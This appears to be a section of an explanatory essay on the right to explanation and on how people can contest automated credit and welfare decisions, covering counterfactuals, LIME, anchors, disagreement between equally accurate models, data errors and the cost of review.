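*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes the best-known moral case for such a right. The case rests on informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and get mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this, because the authorities arrest and execute him without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh argues that powerful institutions that people can't avoid are unfair and illegitimate if they leave people in K.'s position.

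People may need help to act on a clue that something went wrong. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people without a lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing. So Vredenburgh wants organisations to state their rules and the reasons for them, and wants free experts to help people use this information.

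An explanation of how a system works can help someone overturn a wrong decision even if it doesn't describe their own case. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job. The system would estimate that they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they were rightly claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing how the system had handled their own records.

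Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects that a right to explanation would subject automated decisions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. The right may also be impossible to satisfy, since people may be unable to tell which facts made the difference in a complex system's decision, and the system has no motives to report. Taylor would judge automated decisions by their results instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also see an unjustified double standard. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch a wrong decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

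The double-standard objection is weak against Vredenburgh, who asks the same of human bureaucracies. American credit law also treats human and automated decisions alike. Cost is a more serious objection, discussed later in this section.

Checking only a system's results would miss many individual mistakes. The invented lender recorded a missed payment twice for each of eleven applicants, which would hardly affect its approval rates. If a lender refuses 35,000 people a year and 1% of those refusals depend on a wrong record, 350 people are affected, but they are so scattered that statistics are unlikely to reveal them. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on results can protect people's control over their own lives. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* adds that even people who care only about results should often want explanations, because a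 more accurate system can still make things worse if nobody can oversee it properly.

### What makes a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would show that a decision is wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. They distinguish three decisions, which for a lender are:

- The normatively correct decision, $d^*$, approves people who would in fact repay and refuses people who wouldn't.
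- The epistemically correct decision, $d(x)$, approves people whose true chance of repaying, given their details, is above a threshold that the lender has chosen.
- The actual decision, $\hat d(\tilde x)$, relies on the model's estimate of that chance and on the details in the lender's files.

If $y$ is 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who wouldn't, $p$ is the true chance, $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

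$$d^* = y, \qquad d(x) = 1 \text{ if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \hat d(\tilde x) = 1 \text{ if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$$

and otherwise $d(x)$ and $\hat d(\tilde x)$ are 0, which means refusal. The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model is wrong ($\hat p$ instead of $p$) or because the file is wrong ($\tilde x$ instead of $x$).

Suppose the lender requires a chance of repayment above 90%, and 85 of every 100 people with the applicant's income and payment record would repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect for 85 of them. ("Normatively" refers only to the lender's goal, so objecting that 90% is too strict is a different complaint.) The applicant may well be one of the 85 but can't prove it, because nobody can observe a repayment that hasn't happened yet. The applicant can more realistically show that the lender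 has misjudged their chances.

### An error somewhere nearby

An explanation that contradicts common sense seems like good evidence that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on German credit data. The tree rejected one applicant's request for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also suggested that asking for more money helped.

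Two such similar applications should normally get the same answer, so the tree is probably wrong about one of them. But it may have been wrong to approve the larger loan and right to refuse the other. The tree was correct for only 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%, so the tree must make mistakes near many applicants.

Freiesleben and colleagues use an artificial model to show that the same gap exists for LIME and anchors. Each person has a single input, $x$, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the threshold is 50%. The model estimates this chance as $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and as $2 - 2x$ otherwise.

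| $x$ (true chance) | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

A person refused at $x = 0.20$ learns from a counterfactual explanation that they would have been approved at 0.26. People with such similar values should get the same decision, but the refusal at 0.20 is correct and the approval at 0.26 is the mistake. For a person at 0.60, LIME shows that a higher $x$ counts against them when it should count in their favour. Some of the model's estimates must therefore be wrong, yet all its decisions between 0.5 and 0.7 are right.

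A person at 0.55 gets an anchor with the rule that the model approves everyone from 0.26 to 0.74. This conflicts with the sound rule that the lender should refuse anyone below 0.5, and the model does wrongly approve people at 0.49. But the model is right to approve the person at 0.55.

The argument is weaker for anchors than for the other methods. If a rule without exceptions covers the applicant's own case and the model's decision breaks that rule, the decision is wrong. In the example, the rule covers only the person's neighbours. In practice, though, applicants will struggle to find a rule without exceptions. If an applicant says that a lender should never refuse people with large savings, the lender can point to someone whose debts are larger than their savings. Common sense can also mislead people about similar cases, since a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old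 differently.

A clash may still be enough to get a decision reviewed. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should make a lender review a decision from evidence that should make it reverse one, and they require only the first kind for contestability. If an applicant was refused a loan but would have got it by asking for 38 Deutschmarks more, the refusal surely deserves a review.

### When equally good models disagree

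Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is that other models would have produced a different decision, and the lender had no reason to think those models worse. Suppose another rule takes off only 2 points for each missed payment, has a pass mark of 32, and predicts repayment as well as the lender's own. Under that rule, the refused applicant would score 36 − 4 = 32 and get the loan.

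This can easily happen with real models, because developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start training. Bordt and colleagues' two diabetes models, described in an earlier section, were about equally accurate but gave different predictions for 6% of cases.

Imagine that the lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only such choices, and that 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve. If refusing is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approving is correct, 70 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

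$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(\text{share that refuse},\ \text{share that approve})$$

If 30 of 100 models trained on the same data would have approved the applicant, the applicant has a fair complaint, because the result depended partly on which model the lender happened to use. The refusal may still be right, since the 30% is only the chance that a randomly chosen model would approve, and the 70 models that refused may be correct. Even when all 100 models agree, they can all be making the same mistake because they learned from the same data. The formula also doesn't specify how evenly the models must split before the lender should reverse a refusal. Sending every close split to a loan officer would be a reasonable compromise.

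The lender would also have to choose the models fairly. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw them at random from the plausible, accurate ones, without looking at the applicant's details. Otherwise it could pick 100 models that all give the same decision as its own.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Errors in the data are easier to argue about. If one of the applicant's two recorded missed payments belongs to someone else, correcting the record raises the score from 20 to 28, which is still too low for a loan. If both do, the score rises to 36 and the applicant should get the loan. The lender can hardly object that its model might be wrong about the corrected record, because then it would have no good reason to trust the original refusal.

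Sometimes an applicant must correct more than one error to change the decision. Suppose one of the missed payments is an error and the file shows an old salary, although the applicant now earns €38,000. Correcting only the payment gives 28, and correcting only the salary gives 22. Correcting both gives 30, which is just enough. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data the lender used and to try a limited number of changes on the model. The applicant could then find out whether a correction matters before looking for old bank statements.

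A counterfactual is a poor way to find errors in the data behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain level, and her actual ratio is already below it, she will notice the error. But the bank might just as easily send a counterfactual about her savings, which would not reveal the mistake. Showing her the record and asking whether it is right would be simpler and more reliable.

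The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model did not use. One example is the bank's outage, which explains the applicant's missed payment in April. If the outage had also stopped the March payment, the lender would have no missed payments left to hold against the applicant.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal decisions based on more facts are, on average, wrong no more often than ideal decisions based on fewer. The theorem holds for a decision threshold of 50%, but it can fail for a stricter one. Suppose 100 applicants look identical, 92 of them would repay, and the lender requires a chance of repayment above 90%. It approves all of them and makes 8 mistakes. A new fact then splits them into 50 with a 99% chance and 50 with an 85% chance. The lender now refuses the second 50, about 42 of whom would have repaid. It makes far fewer bad loans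 but many more mistakes overall, so extra facts that help the lender don't always help applicants as a group.

Applicants will also tend to mention only the facts that help them, so the lender has to judge whether a fact is true and how much it matters. The applicant has to explain why the fact makes repayment more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation, which a scoring rule can't handle alone.

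Decision-makers also have a moral reason to listen. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. A lender that refuses to hear about an outage at its own bank seems to clearly violate it.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

Counterfactuals are more useful for challenging discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If an applicant learns that they would have got a job interview if they were white, with everything else the same, the problem is in the decision about them and not just in how a similar applicant would be treated. Huang and Grote think this can be enough to challenge the decision, even if a smaller change to some other fact would also have led to an interview.

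An organisation that sends only one counterfactual is unlikely to choose one that reveals discrimination, because advice on getting a better decision concerns facts that people can change, and evidence of discrimination usually concerns facts that they can't. To find discrimination, the organisation would also have to test combinations of characteristics. For example, a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and accept her only if both her race and her sex were different. With three such characteristics, each with two values, there are 7 combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

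Counterfactuals can also help when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person, but only if that person knows a great deal. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model wouldn't have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him. To contest the prediction, he has to know how diet, iron, fatigue and his own condition are connected.

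Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own queries to the model. The refused applicant might ask:

| Query | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| What if I had missed one payment instead of two? | 28 | Refuse |
| What if I had missed none? | 36 | Approve |
| What if I earned €38,000 and had missed one payment? | 30 | Approve |
| What if I were of the opposite sex? | 20 | Refuse |

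The applicant now knows which errors would be worth proving, and the lender couldn't choose a convenient explanation. The last answer rules out direct use of sex but not the use of a proxy for it. An applicant with a specific suspicion should test it first, and one who doesn't know what to suspect could use the queries to test very different facts.

A limit is necessary because the answers can give away the model or other people's data. Anyone who knew that the invented rule was a weighted sum of two inputs could work out the whole formula from three scores: their own, one with a different income and one with a different number of missed payments. The lender could give away less by revealing only the decisions, but the applicant would then learn less too. Neither Huang and Grote nor Freiesleben and colleagues tested their proposals on real applicants, so nobody knows how many queries people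 would need or how many wrong decisions they would find.

### Who should do the work?

Even with good access, people may not know what to look for. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache, who knows their own habits better than anyone but doesn't know which ones matter until a doctor asks the right questions. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have connected it with a personality test. Like Vredenburgh, Huang and Grote would therefore add case workers who know the model, the subject and earlier cases.

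Removing such help can do harm. When the US state of Indiana tried automating decisions on welfare eligibility, people got notices of "failure to cooperate". Earlier, they could have phoned their case worker to find out which signature or document was missing. A state senator complained that they now had nobody to call.

Helping people contest decisions costs money. If 5% of a lender's 35,000 refused applicants asked for a review each year and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 875 hours, or roughly half of one employee's time. (These figures are invented, and a contested hiring decision could take much longer.) Training extra models would cost more still. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to let people contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. That argument is persuasive for mortgages but less so for a €10 phone contract.

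Gaming is a smaller problem when people contest a decision than when they seek recourse. Telling people what income they need can tempt them to lie, and Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people are better able to game the system. But someone who says a missed payment isn't theirs has to prove it, and the lender can check. Queries could still show people which lies would help them, so a lender that allows queries has to verify the answers on its forms.

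A regulator could take over some of this work. It can run a lender's model on thousands of cases, measure how often equally good models disagree, and look for discrimination that no single applicant would notice. It can also protect people who never ask for anything. But it can't know that one applicant's March payment belonged to somebody else. A case worker or consumer group can do some of both, hearing individual stories and noticing when 20 of them mention the same outage.

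People who find an error also need someone with the power to act on it. In *What goes into an explanation?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, counts telling people whom to contact for a human review as part of an explanation. Vredenburgh points out that an explanation can't overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that the process is little use to people who don't know whether they should appeal. The applicant might prove that both missed payments belong to someone else and still lose if the reviewing officer has four minutes for the case and needs a manager's signature to change the result.
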